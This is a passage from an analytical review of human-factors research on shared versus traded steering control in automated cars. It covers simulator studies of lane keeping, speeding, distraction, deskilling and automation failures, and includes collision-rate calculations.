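Petermeijer points out that traded control doesn't remove the disagreement either. If the automation drives too close to a parked car, the driver has to take over under traded control or steer against the automation under shared control. He expects drivers to find both annoying, although drivers in his own test-track study preferred shared control.

Some conflict may therefore be inevitable, but its frequency and strength depend on the automation and the controller. The amount of conflict also seems to matter to drivers. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, the 24 participants felt less understood by the car when their torques conflicted more with the automation's. The study used deliberately basic controllers, so a more adaptive design might do better.

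### What happens when the help stops

De Winter and Dodou worried that drivers would adapt to the guidance and then steer badly without it. They described an experiment in which a robotic device pushed people's hands sideways as they reached for a target. With practice, people learned to compensate and reach straight for the target, but when the force unexpectedly disappeared, their hands veered off in the opposite direction. A driver might make a similar error when shared control switches on or off.

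They also drew on the guidance hypothesis, which holds that extra feedback improves performance while people have it but leaves them worse off when it is gone. In a 1994 experiment, people learned to move a lever to a target angle without seeing it. For one group, a block stopped the lever at the target in 83 percent of practice trials. The other group had the block in 50 percent of trials at first and 16 percent by the end. Once the researchers removed the block, the group that had practiced with it more often was less accurate, and the difference was particularly large after a night's sleep.

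The experiment is only loosely comparable to driving. Drivers can see the road, most already know how to steer, and they can overpower the guidance, whereas nobody in the experiment could push through the block. It is better evidence that guidance interferes with learning a skill than that it erodes an existing one.

Skills like steering also seem to come back fairly quickly. In a 1958 experiment described by de Winter and colleagues, people took a break of one or two years from a task in which they kept a model plane level and pointed straight ahead. They were worse when they returned, but recovered in about 15 minutes. That recovery time is less reassuring for a driver whose automation fails in a curve than for one who borrows an older car.

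De Winter and Dodou recommend helping drivers only when they need it. They cite an experiment in which people without a license learned to keep a simulated car in its lane. One group's seats vibrated when the car was more than half a meter from the middle of the lane, and another group's vibrated when it was within half a meter. The first group kept to the lane better, both during practice and after the vibrations stopped.

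This kind of help leaves the driver steering almost all the time, unlike the delegation to automation that de Winter defended in 2022, which would give drivers even less practice. He acknowledges that deskilling is a pitfall of traded control, but calls it speculative to claim that sharing does less harm. He suggests that sharing could do more harm, because drivers would alternate between cars whose steering feels different, but this is just as speculative.

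### Keeping people's errors in the loop

De Winter's broadest objection comes from Sheridan's *Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?* (1995). As de Winter presents the argument, people give slow and unreliable input, so keeping them in the loop also keeps their errors. This is why high-speed trains and nuclear power plants exclude their operators from control in critical situations. Sheridan later wrote in *Automation as alien* that sensors and computers now clearly exceed people in many abilities that a list from over sixty years earlier had credited to humans.

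But Sheridan also warned in 1995 that people may perform poorly as monitors and as backups when automation fails. Traded control gives drivers this job if the automation still needs supervision. His argument is a much stronger case against involving people at all than for having them supervise instead of steer.

De Winter adds that human error causes most road deaths. Petermeijer calls this a fallacious argument for automation, because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so a car that works as designed can't be at fault. The statistic also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent, including those that automation would have caused.

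A simple comparison shows what each side needs to be true. Over some fixed distance, sharing leads to fewer crashes than trading if:

N (mt − ms) > h

- N is the number of automation errors that would cause a crash if the driver did nothing.
- mt and ms are the shares of those errors that drivers fail to correct under traded and shared control.
- h is the number of crashes that drivers cause by their own mistakes while sharing, and that the automation would have avoided by itself.

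Suppose, for illustration, that N is 100 and drivers miss 5 percent of the errors under traded control and 2 percent under shared control. Sharing then prevents three crashes. If drivers' own mistakes cause one crash, the net reduction is two. Abbink's case depends on the difference between the two miss rates, which experiments can measure. De Winter emphasizes h and expects N to keep falling as automation improves.

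Haptic authority complicates the comparison because a designer can't use it to adjust h without also affecting ms. Abbink, Mulder and Boer expect stiffer guidance to improve performance as long as the driver agrees with the automation and it doesn't fail. Stiffer guidance may therefore reduce h by preventing more of the driver's mistakes. But it also makes the automation's mistakes harder to overrule, which could raise ms.

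### Does emergency braking count?

Automatic emergency braking is de Winter's best example of traded control that works, and regulators require it because good evidence shows that it improves safety. Abbink wants to leave it out of the debate because it acts only when a human no longer has time to respond, for instance less than 0.8 seconds before a crash. It can't handle ordinary car-following, and he says no driver keeps her foot on the gas and trusts it to stop the car.

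De Winter accuses him of protecting his claim by excluding the counterexample of emergency braking. De Winter compares this to critics who, after a computer beat the world chess champion, said chess no longer showed real intelligence. The accusation isn't entirely fair, since the definition of shared control that Abbink and others published in 2018 already excluded tasks that a human couldn't do alone. But although emergency braking isn't shared control under that definition, this gives no reason to treat it as irrelevant to a claim that drivers and automation should not trade control.

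The roles of the driver and the automation seem more important than the definition. The automation is the backup in emergency braking, whereas partial automation makes the driver the backup. Emergency braking is therefore good evidence against a rule that control should never be traded, but it provides very little evidence about how well people supervise automation. A car could have both shared steering and emergency braking.

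Automated evasive steering is a harder case for Abbink, because the driver may already be turning the wheel when the system acts. De Winter calculates from a simulator experiment that full automation would cause fewer collisions in emergencies than shared control, even if it steered wrongly a quarter of the time. Like emergency braking, though, evasive steering lasts only a few seconds, and the driver has nothing to monitor beforehand.

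### Complexity and time

Petermeijer reconciles the two positions by arguing that trading and sharing control suit different environments. Where driving is simple, such as on a highway, automation outperforms people and drivers rarely have to intervene, so traded control works best. As the environment becomes more complex, the automation's errors become more frequent and harder to predict, and a driver who is already steering can correct them as they occur. In the most complex traffic, such as in a crowded city center, even shared control has to disengage, and the driver steers alone.

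De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with curves of performance against complexity, which they say are hypothetical. The curve for manual driving is an inverted U, because drivers get drowsy when there is too little to do and overloaded when there is too much. The curve for shared control stays above it across a wide range of environments. Nobody measured where the curves cross, so a carmaker can't use them to decide which roads are simple enough for traded control. Better automation would also move the crossing points.

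The time budget, meaning how long the driver has to take over, is easier to apply. Drivers make few mistakes when they have plenty of warning, which favors traded control, but mistakes are common when they have little, which favors sharing. Petermeijer's example of a suitable traded system is Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 automation, which lets the driver do other things while the car drives. He says it works on certain highway sections at up to 60 kilometers per hour and can give the driver 10 seconds' warning to take over. In cities, designers don't know beforehand how much time there will be, so he recommends either sharing or keeping the driver's hands near the wheel.

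Automation can fail silently, with no warning to the driver, even on an empty highway. The driver may therefore occasionally have very little time to respond, even on a road that is almost always simple for the automation. Changing methods to suit the road would also create more transitions between steering alone, sharing control and supervising. De Winter notes that mode errors become more likely when automation has many modes and changes between them by itself.

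### Better automation and rarer failures

George and colleagues reported in 2026 that early deployments of fully automated vehicles have reduced some types of crash, which supports de Winter's view that Abbink underestimated the technology. They also reported that most driving automation on sale is still Level 2. Abbink had said that traded control would be best once carmakers could take responsibility while the automation was driving. Level 2 systems don't meet that condition, even if they make far fewer errors than they did in 2022, because the driver is still responsible.

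Fewer automation errors may also leave drivers less prepared for those that remain. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* states that drivers are usually less engaged when automation is more reliable. Petermeijer cites the "lumberjack hypothesis" (taller trees fall harder), which predicts that the better automation performs routinely, the worse the consequences when it fails. In one experiment cited in the debate, drivers who had used perfectly reliable automation braked later in a take-over than those whose automation had worked half the time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces this concern to Bainbridge, who observed that more advanced systems make the operator's contribution more crucial and that an unskilled monitor wouldn't know what to look for.

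Better automation can still reduce crashes overall, even if it makes drivers less attentive. In the earlier example of traded control, drivers missed 5 percent of 100 automation errors, which led to five crashes. If better automation made only 10 errors but drivers missed 20 percent of them, there would be two crashes. Crashes would increase only if drivers missed more than 50 percent of the 10 errors.

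It does affect the choice between trading and sharing. With 10 automation errors and the original miss rates, sharing prevents 0.3 crashes, fewer than the one crash caused by drivers' own mistakes, so trading is safer. If the miss rate rises to 20 percent under traded control but stays at 2 percent under shared control, sharing prevents 1.8 crashes and is safer again. But people who share the steering may also come to rely on the automation, as de Winter and Dodou feared. If they miss 12 percent of its errors instead of 2 percent, sharing prevents 0.8 crashes and trading is slightly safer.

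## Simulator experiments on ordinary driving

Most driving is uneventful, and researchers have mostly tested shared steering in these conditions, without automation errors. They usually have the same people drive a quiet simulated road with and without guidance, often at a fixed speed, and measure how well they keep to the lane and how much effort it takes. With guidance, people generally keep to the lane better and find the driving easier. The effect on their attention is much less clear, and people who can choose their own speed may drive faster with guidance.

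### Keeping to the lane

*Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012) compared shared steering with manual steering and with hands-off driving. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) cites this work as part of the evidence that guidance improves lane keeping, increases safety margins and makes driving feel less demanding. Melman and colleagues also point out that Mulder and colleagues held speed constant. Later experiments at Delft reused the controller's settings, which makes the results easier to compare.

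In one of those experiments, 32 people, mostly young men, drove five times along an empty road with a lane 3.6 meters wide. The car kept to 100 km/h by itself. Without guidance, the drivers averaged 23 centimeters from the middle of the lane. The average fell to 16 centimeters with continuous guidance and 14 with guidance twice as strong.

A few centimeters matter little in a lane that wide. Each driver's largest error is more relevant to safety, and it fell from an average of 77 centimeters to 59 with normal guidance and 55 with strong guidance. Two systems that applied no torque until the car was heading more than half a meter off the middle performed just as well, at 60 and 55 centimeters. Researchers call this bandwidth guidance, and it resembles the lane-keeping assistance in many cars, which acts only near the lane markings. So preventing large errors doesn't seem to require continuous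 torque. Continuous guidance was more precise, though, and participants were more satisfied with it than with the simpler bandwidth system, whose on-off torque some found annoying and hard to interpret.

The drivers also rated their workload lower with continuous guidance, at 28 out of 100 with the normal version and 24 with the strong one, compared with 35 without guidance. But they were no quicker to press a button when a red square appeared on the screen, taking about 0.61 seconds in all three cases. Griffiths and Gillespie had found only a slight gain in their reaction test, so these tests provide little evidence that guidance frees mental capacity.

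Drivers' average torque on the wheel rose from 0.64 Nm without guidance to 0.85 Nm with the normal version and 0.93 Nm with the strong one. Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard attribute this kind of increase to conflict between driver and automation. But among the ten men who wore the grip armband in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, typical torque during lane changes fell from 1.10 Nm to 0.60 Nm with strong guidance of fixed strength. Cones marked the route for the lane change and the controller's reference trajectory followed the same route, so driver and automation probably conflicted less.

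### Driving faster with guidance

Melman and colleagues let 24 people choose their own speed on a simulated road 13.9 kilometers long, because drivers held to a fixed speed can't use steering help to arrive sooner. Cones on both sides marked a lane 2.2 meters wide, leaving 20 centimeters on either side of the car. A red dot appeared on the screen whenever someone hit a cone. The researchers asked people to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible, and gave no advice about speed.

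Each person drove without guidance and with three kinds of it:

- Continuous guidance pushed toward the middle of the lane at any speed.
- Fading guidance was identical up to 125 km/h, then weakened until it disappeared at 130 km/h.
- Bandwidth guidance started only when the controller predicted that the car would be more than 20 centimeters from the middle, which meant it was about to hit a cone.

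| | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Average distance from the middle (cm) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Typical time before the car would leave the lane (s) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Workload, as rated by drivers (out of 100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

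People drove 7.6 km/h faster on average with continuous guidance than without it, on both straights and curves. Melman and colleagues suggest that guidance made driving feel less risky, and that people used some of the extra margin to speed up. De Winter lists this behavioral adaptation as a pitfall.

Even at the higher speed, drivers with guidance spent half as much time outside the cones as they had without it, and would have taken longer to leave the lane. They were arguably safer with guidance on a road that it could handle. The higher speed is a danger when something happens that the guidance can't handle, such as an obstacle or a failed sensor. At 113.3 km/h, a car has about 15 percent more kinetic energy than at 105.7 km/h, and the driver has less time to react.

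The road ended in a sharp curve that the car could take at no more than about 125 km/h. The two largest lane-keeping errors in the curve, 1.4 and 0.6 meters, both occurred with continuous guidance. One of the drivers who made them entered at 135 km/h, faster than anyone else in any condition. But these are only two cases, and lane keeping in the curve did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

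Fading guidance removed the speed increase, even though it was identical to continuous guidance for 95 percent of the driving time. During the test, 14 of the 24 people never drove fast enough to feel it weaken. They had all felt it weaken in a practice run, when the researchers had them exceed 130 km/h at least once, so expecting to lose the help may have been enough to slow them down. People may also have inferred from the practice run what speed the researchers considered too high. Melman and colleagues acknowledge that carmakers might struggle to justify a system that leaves drivers on their own at high speed.

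The result for bandwidth guidance is less clear. Melman and colleagues conclude that it prevented speeding, but drivers using it averaged 108.3 km/h, which was not significantly faster than without guidance or significantly slower than with continuous guidance.

They designed the experiment to bring out a change in speed if there was one. The narrow lane and the red dots made it obvious to drivers that the guidance was helping. In an earlier experiment they describe, which had neither feature, 12 people drove with guidance and 12 others without, and their speeds did not differ significantly. But people's usual speeds vary so much that a comparison between groups of 12 could easily miss a difference of 7 km/h. People also had only about 13 minutes with each kind of guidance, and trust in such systems develops over weeks or months, so the effect might grow with use.

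### Haptic gas pedals

Results for gas pedals that push back are mixed. De Winter and colleagues see modest gains in car following at best, although the Minneapolis drivers liked their haptic pedal. How abruptly the force starts seems to matter. Melman and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave fairly low ratings to gas pedals and steering wheels that intervened abruptly. They suggest that sudden forces can trigger unwanted reflexes and are hard to keep from coming too often or too late.

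Melman and colleagues' experiment had no other traffic, so a pedal could have reduced the speeding only by responding to the speed itself, not to the gap to a car ahead.

### Distracted and tired drivers

Guidance might be most useful to a driver who isn't concentrating. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* with 18 people, nearly all young men, who made double lane changes at a fixed 50 km/h. In half the trials they also heard a number every three seconds and had to add it to the one before. This occupied their thoughts but left their eyes and hands free.

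Drivers drove without guidance, with fixed-strength guidance, and with adaptive guidance that weakened as their grip tightened. When distracted, they finished the first lane change 43 centimeters from the middle of the new lane without guidance, 36 with fixed guidance and 32 with adaptive guidance. Guidance made no clear difference in the second lane change.

In the first lane change, attentive drivers without guidance were also 43 centimeters from the middle, so there is little reason to say that guidance made up for the distraction. Guidance helped both groups with a maneuver that people find hard to do precisely. Without guidance, the distracted drivers turned the wheel less far than the attentive ones, but with guidance they turned it about as far. Wang and colleagues say that guidance restored their steering activity. But the motor also turns the wheel, and drivers exerted less torque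 with guidance, so the motor probably produced some of the restored activity.

The comparison between fixed and adaptive guidance has the same weakness as in the earlier armband experiment. People gripped the wheel with about 7 percent of their maximum strength, so the adaptive guidance would have stayed at around 93 percent of the strength set for an automated lane change, while the fixed guidance was at 25 percent. If the adaptive guidance was better, that may well be because it was stronger.

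Distracted drivers held the wheel slightly more loosely with fixed guidance, at 6.3 percent of their maximum grip instead of 6.9. Wang and colleagues interpret this as drivers handing more control to the motor, which critics of shared control worry about. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers classed the difference as only a statistical tendency. Grip also didn't loosen with the adaptive guidance (7.1 percent), although that guidance was almost four times as strong and gave drivers more reason to let the motor steer. In their earlier experiment with ten attentive drivers, they found no significant difference in grip between any of the conditions.

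Without guidance, the arithmetic raised drivers' workload ratings from 44 to 71 out of 100. Distracted drivers gave ratings of 68 with fixed guidance and 66 with adaptive guidance. The researchers conclude that guidance lowers workload, but its overall effect on these ratings was not statistically significant. They did not measure how well drivers did the arithmetic, which might have been a better test of whether guidance left them more capacity to think.

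In the introduction to their driver model, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which guidance reduced fatigued drivers' risk of leaving the lane. They also cite experiments in which it improved lane keeping when drivers could see little of the road, as in dense fog. Keeping a tired driver in her lane is a safety benefit, but the motor can do that without making her more alert, and she may still fail to notice that traffic ahead has stopped.

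The data for that driver model came from an experiment on gaze and steering, in which the men had to follow the middle of a lane as accurately as they could at 60 km/h. One number in the model represents how much torque a driver applies for a given target steering angle, which is based on what he sees of the road. For most of the men, this number was lower with guidance than without, and it tended to fall more in those who relied more on the motor. The lower number doesn't show that they looked at the road differently, because they could have watched it just as closely and left some of the work to the motor.

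Guidance reduced the need to look in the early blank-screen experiments, but drivers may still choose to look just as much. Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard had 26 people drive with guidance, with a display of the car's predicted path, or with both. People made fewer steering corrections on straights with both than with guidance alone, and they preferred the combination. Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard recommend studying gaze next, which is important for engagement because a display like this could draw drivers' eyes toward hazards or away from them.

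### Whether guidance weakens skill

If the guidance hypothesis is right, people should learn better when their help shrinks during practice. Shen and colleagues applied this idea to their racing trainer, which teaches a much harder skill than moving a lever. Before each practice run, the system set the level of assistance based on how well the trainee had been driving, gradually reducing it as the trainee improved. They compared this method with practicing unassisted and with practicing under full assistance throughout. The trainees whose help faded became better and more consistent racing drivers than those in either of the other groups.

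They did better than people with full assistance, which fits the guidance hypothesis. With full assistance, a trainee can feel a good racing line but has little chance to make a mistake and correct it. They also did better than people who practiced alone. This supports shared control because it suggests that pushing on the wheel can teach people something if the help goes away in time. Other researchers have instead used the motor to disturb people's steering so that they get better at correcting it.

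The trainees were learning only part of racing, because the automation controlled the speed. Shen and colleagues capped it at 27.5 meters per second (99 km/h) because without a limit even minor steering disagreements caused serious failures. The trainees were also learning a new skill, whereas most people who buy a car with shared steering already know how to steer. A commuter's guidance would normally stay at the same strength for years, which is more like full assistance than fading assistance. Whether such guidance erodes an existing skill is a separate question from whether it slows learning.

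De Winter and colleagues say that evidence of deskilling from automation is scarce. To prove deskilling, researchers would have to follow people for a long time while one group agreed to do without the automation. Earlier research gives some reason to expect steering skill to last fairly well, because people generally remember how to keep something on target better than they remember step-by-step procedures. But those older experiments studied breaks from practice. They don't cover a driver with constant guidance, who would still be practicing, but with less torque and fewer errors to correct.

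Bandwidth guidance may pose less risk to drivers' skill than continuous guidance. It was inactive for 84 percent of the driving time in Melman and colleagues' experiment, and help that came only after large errors also did better in the vibrating-seat experiment. However, drivers steer less precisely with bandwidth guidance than with continuous guidance and find the driving more demanding.

### What comparisons with manual driving can show

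Almost all of these experiments compare guidance with unassisted steering. That makes sense for judging a driver aid, but it doesn't test the main claim for shared control, that drivers who share the steering stay more engaged than drivers who supervise the automation. Unassisted drivers already steer all the time, so guidance can hardly make them more involved. As of 2022, De Winter and colleagues knew of only a few experiments that directly compared shared and traded control. They also cite a review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 automation. Researchers have studied both methods a great deal, but mostly separately and with different measures.

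The sessions were also short. Drivers had about 7 minutes with each system in the 32-person experiment and 13 in the one by Melman and colleagues, and a double lane change lasted about 8 seconds. People who know researchers are recording them will probably pay attention for that long with or without guidance. Many participants were young men or had links to a technical university, and may have understood the systems better than most drivers would.

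IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016), a tutorial whose presenters included Abbink and Petermeijer, describes tests that show gains in lane keeping and steering effort as evaluation "within design scope". The presenters ask researchers to test at the edge of that scope as well, and to expose limitations caused by misuse or designers' assumptions. Driving on an empty road, where the middle of the lane is always the right position, is well within the design scope of these controllers.

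Lane position is a particularly poor measure of engagement because the motor can keep the car in its lane by itself. The researchers who tested 32 drivers also calculated how well the car would have kept to the lane if the driver had let go of the wheel. With normal guidance, it would have been 29 centimeters from the middle on average. Drivers alone averaged 23 centimeters and drivers with guidance averaged 16, so both the driver and the motor were contributing. With strong guidance, the car would have averaged 16 centimeters with nobody holding the wheel, compared with 14 when people drove. A driver could therefore have let go and still kept to the lane better than the average person steering without help. A few drivers resisted the strong guidance, but others almost released the wheel.

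## Simulator experiments on failures and emergencies

If guidance can keep the car in its lane by itself, the main reason to keep a driver steering is that the automation will sometimes be wrong. Researchers have tested this in simulators by making the automation shut down in a curve, fail to detect an obstacle or steer toward another vehicle. Drivers who share the steering have mostly coped better with these errors than drivers who supervise. But in emergencies that the automation would have handled correctly, drivers who share the steering can cause collisions by interfering with its steering.

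### A failure in a curve

*Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which ten people drove a simulated car along a winding two-way road, using a sidestick that pushed back against the hand. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve. Five people were driving with strong guidance, which did most of the steering but left them to add some force in curves, and all five stayed on the road. The other five were using full automation, and all of them ran off the road.

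Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the groups were tiny. If the type of automation had made no difference, the probability that the five drivers who left the road were exactly the five using full automation would be 1 in 252.

Flemisch and colleagues freed the drivers with full automation from the driving task completely, including supervision, and allowed them to take their hands off the stick, which is closer to Level 3 than to partial automation. In runs with a visual search task on a screen beside them, people completed an average of 35 searches with full automation and 7 when driving manually, so they evidently used the freedom to look away. Drivers who had been told to watch the road might have done better in the curve.

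In the experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, a warning sounded when the automation failed, although De Winter and colleagues describe the failure as silent. The experiment therefore tested how well people take over once alerted, and provides little evidence about whether they notice an error by themselves. Some of the drivers who shared control strayed briefly into the opposite lane, where they could have met oncoming traffic, whereas De Winter and colleagues say that these drivers kept the car in its lane. Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and had not yet analyzed them statistically.

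De Winter objects that sensors will rarely fail completely just before a curve while the driver doesn't know she is responsible. That is fair, but automation can also fail in more ordinary ways, such as not detecting another vehicle.

### A motorcyclist the automation doesn't detect

George and colleagues tested this kind of error without warning and directly compared shared control with traded control. Their 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and held a motorized steering wheel. The car drove along 1.4 kilometers of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, pulling into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached.

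The automation followed a prerecorded path. In every automated trial, this path would take the car into the side of a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, as if the sensors had missed the motorcyclist. A second motorcyclist was never in danger. The researchers varied the first motorcyclist's position between trials so that drivers couldn't learn when to expect the failure.

Each person drove once without automation, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. The traded-control system was the one in the earlier example, with an override threshold of 0.2 Nm and an automatic return.

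The researchers report the differences as standardized coefficients. For each measure, they expressed every trial's result as a number of standard deviations (the typical spread of the results) above or below the average, then estimated the difference between the two modes, allowing for differences between people. A coefficient of 1.33 for reaction time means that drivers took 1.33 standard deviations longer to react under traded control than under shared control. Readers can't tell from this how many seconds longer drivers took, but they can compare very different measures on one scale.

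| | Traded control relative to shared control (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | +1.33 | below 0.001 |
| Maximum driver torque | +0.57 | below 0.001 |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Torque conflict | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Jerk (abruptness of the car's motion) | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 |
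| Deviation from the automation's path | −0.10 | 0.48 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two modes had the same effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner, needed less peak steering force, and kept a longer minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time in which the car would have hit the motorcyclist if both had continued as they were.

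These differences vary widely in size. With equal numbers of trials in each mode, squaring half the coefficient gives roughly the share of the variation that the mode accounts for. The mode accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in reaction time, 8 percent in maximum torque and 3 percent in minimum time to collision. Minimum time to collision, the measure closest to safety, therefore differed least, and most of its variation came from something other than whether drivers shared or traded control.

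It is also the least certain of the four. If there are no real effects, eight independent comparisons have about a one in three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. George and colleagues predicted the direction of the difference beforehand, which makes it more credible, but a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a strict correction for eight tests. None of their measures counts collisions, so the experiment doesn't provide the miss rates needed to compare crashes under the two methods.

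### What counts as a reaction

The largest differences, in reaction time and takeovers, depend partly on how the researchers defined these measures. In both modes, they measured reaction time from when the automation's torque began to rise sharply. The measurement ended when the driver's torque first conflicted with the automation's under shared control, and when the driver took authority from the automation under traded control.

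A driver who is already holding the wheel resists as soon as it turns, even with relaxed arms, so her torque can conflict with the motor's before she notices the motorcyclist. A driver who is supervising with a light grip, or with her hands in her lap, doesn't produce this early signal. Some of the difference in reaction time may therefore reflect where drivers had their hands rather than how soon they understood the danger. Holding the wheel could still help, since even passive resistance slows the car's move toward the motorcyclist, but this benefit comes more from the position of the hands than from greater awareness.

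The takeover count has a similar problem. Under shared control, every new conflict between the torques counted as a takeover, whereas under traded control a driver could take over again only after the automation had returned, which took at least a second. Much of the higher count under shared control could come from this difference, though George and colleagues interpret it as a sign that drivers were more engaged and ready to act.

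Maximum torque is easier to interpret because it means the same thing in both modes. The result is somewhat surprising because in the earlier example with two springs, the driver needed far less torque under traded control, since the automation disengaged at 0.2 Nm. But that example involved holding the wheel still, while here drivers had to swerve, and those who reacted later may have had to turn harder. The resistance also vanished as drivers took over, and participants complained about having to readjust after abrupt takeovers.

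The researchers found no significant difference in torque conflict (p = 0.42), which is odd. They counted conflict only above 0.2 Nm, the same threshold at which the traded system was supposed to start giving way, so that system should have produced very little. Perhaps the automation took a moment to let go, or resumed while the driver was still steering. In any case, with 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

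### Feeling in control

After each trial, participants rated the automation on seven questions. They rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the automation, working together with it, safety, and trust. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, because they had made no predictions about them and didn't correct for the number of tests.

Participants rated their sense of responsibility high, and about equally so, under traded and shared control. In the comments, one participant reported feeling less responsible under traded control because of being physically disengaged from the wheel, and another felt less responsible under shared control when the motor seemed to force a move.

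George and colleagues expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings for control. Complacency does not easily explain this, because drivers using shared control both reacted faster and gave higher ratings. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which gives people a stronger sense of having done something. If so, asking drivers whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are ready to intervene.

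### Failures that drivers expect

The instructions warned participants that the automation "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions", and told them to intervene when it behaved unsafely. It then failed once in every automated trial, or about every 100 seconds. People supervising automation this unreliable are unlikely to settle into reading messages.

This probably helped traded control more than shared control, because advocates of sharing expect it to keep drivers attentive anyway. With failures months apart, supervising drivers might react much later than they did here. But after months of correct guidance, drivers who share the steering might get used to giving way to the motor, as de Winter and Dodou feared, and let it take them toward the motorcyclist. An experiment with about 14 minutes of driving can't show which effect would be larger.

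Another limitation is that the controllers were deliberately basic. The shared controller didn't adapt its path to the driver, and the traded controller gave no warnings. The traded controller may also have been at a disadvantage because it resumed steering automatically, so a driver who had just steered away from a motorcyclist could feel the wheel start to turn again.

All participants were between 23 and 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft. The researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation, not as general findings about drivers. The experiment is still one of the most direct tests available of the main claim that sharing helps people catch silent failures. The results favor sharing, but it is much less clear how much safer it makes people.

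### When either side can miss an obstacle

Drivers miss things too, and ideally the driver and the automation would cover for each other. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested this with 11 drivers at the University of Michigan. The simulated vehicle traveled at a constant 10 meters per second along a road with ten obstacles on its centerline. Both the driver and the automation could detect six of them. Two were invisible to the driver, and the automation failed to detect another two. The driver had about 4 seconds to avoid each obstacle after it appeared.

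The researchers compared three ways of combining driver and automation:

- With "Autopilot", the driver took over or handed back the steering by pressing a button on the wheel.
- With "Active Safety", the automation took over when it anticipated a collision.
- With haptic shared control, both steered all the time.

Each person drove three runs with each method, so the group met 66 obstacles of each hidden kind per method. Haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. Autopilot did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and Active Safety did worst when the driver couldn't see one.

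The Autopilot result makes sense because the driver had only 4 seconds to see the obstacle, realize that the automation wasn't avoiding it, press the button and steer. The Active Safety result is more surprising, because such a system is meant to intervene when the driver misses something. But the driver saw an empty road and felt the wheel turn for no apparent reason. De Winter and colleagues note that participants in this experiment were often unwilling to let go and give authority to the automation.

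Under haptic shared control, a driver should let the motor steer if she feels a pull but sees no obstacle, and steer by herself if she sees an obstacle but feels no pull. De Winter and Dodou expected uncertainty over who is in charge to slow drivers down. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that people could manage this uncertainty, at least when they knew that both kinds of error would occur.

When either the driver or the automation missed an obstacle, sharing control led to fewer collisions than letting the one that missed it steer alone. But sharing control also occasionally caused a collision with an obstacle that both had detected. The two springs suggest how this can happen. An obstacle on the centerline can be passed on either side. If the driver aims for −10° and an equally stiff automation aims for +10°, the wheel settles at 0° and the car drives straight into an obstacle that either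 would have avoided alone.

The Michigan controller partly protected against this by planning a new path every 0.3 seconds from the current steering angle, so it could follow the driver's choice of side. A controller with a fixed reference trajectory would be more likely to keep pushing the other way.

Four out of ten obstacles involved an error by one side, far more than on any real road. The drivers knew about them in advance and had nothing else to do, so this experiment, like the one with the motorcyclist, tested people who were already on guard.

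### Strong and weak guidance in emergencies

De Winter's best evidence for traded control comes from emergencies in which the automation steers correctly. In a simulator experiment that de Winter and colleagues discuss, 48 people drove with automation that steered around a pedestrian. The experimenters tested three designs. One disconnected the steering wheel during the maneuver, so the driver could not influence the car. The other two kept the wheel connected, one with strong guidance and one with weak.

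The experimenters also introduced two errors. "Idle" automation didn't respond to the pedestrian, and "adversarial" automation steered into oncoming traffic.

Strong guidance led to significantly fewer collisions than weak guidance when the automation was correct, but to more when it was faulty, which is the expected drawback of high haptic authority. Drivers with a connected wheel compensated for some of the automation's errors, although the designs differed significantly for only one of the two kinds of error.

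The experiment found no significant increase in the time drivers took to resume steering after the car had disconnected their wheel, which weakens one practical argument for keeping the wheel connected.

### De Winter's collision estimate

From these results, de Winter estimates that if the automation steered correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 emergencies and adversarially in the other 1 percent, there would be 10 collisions with the wheel disconnected, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

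With the wheel disconnected, the car crashes whenever the automation steers wrongly and never otherwise. With the wheel connected, collisions per 1,000 emergencies are:

1,000 × [(1 − f) a + f b]

- f is the share of emergencies in which the automation steers wrongly.
- a is the collision rate when it steers correctly.
- b is the collision rate when it steers into oncoming traffic.

At 99 percent reliability, b hardly matters because adversarial steering is so rare. The estimate of 55 collisions with strong guidance therefore requires a to be about 5 percent, and the estimate of 228 with weak guidance requires 22 or 23 percent. Nearly all the collisions in de Winter's estimate for shared control thus happen when the automation is right but the driver holds it back or doesn't add enough steering.

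Shared control overtakes full automation when the automation's errors become common enough. The two have equal numbers of collisions when:

f = a / (1 + a − b)

If drivers could correct every adversarial maneuver, strong guidance would become safer than full automation once the automation steered wrongly in more than about 5 percent of emergencies, and weak guidance once it did so in more than about 19 percent. Drivers were far from correcting every maneuver. If full automation is still safer at 75 percent reliability, as de Winter claims, drivers must have crashed in at least 86 percent of the adversarial cases with strong guidance and 32 percent with weak guidance.

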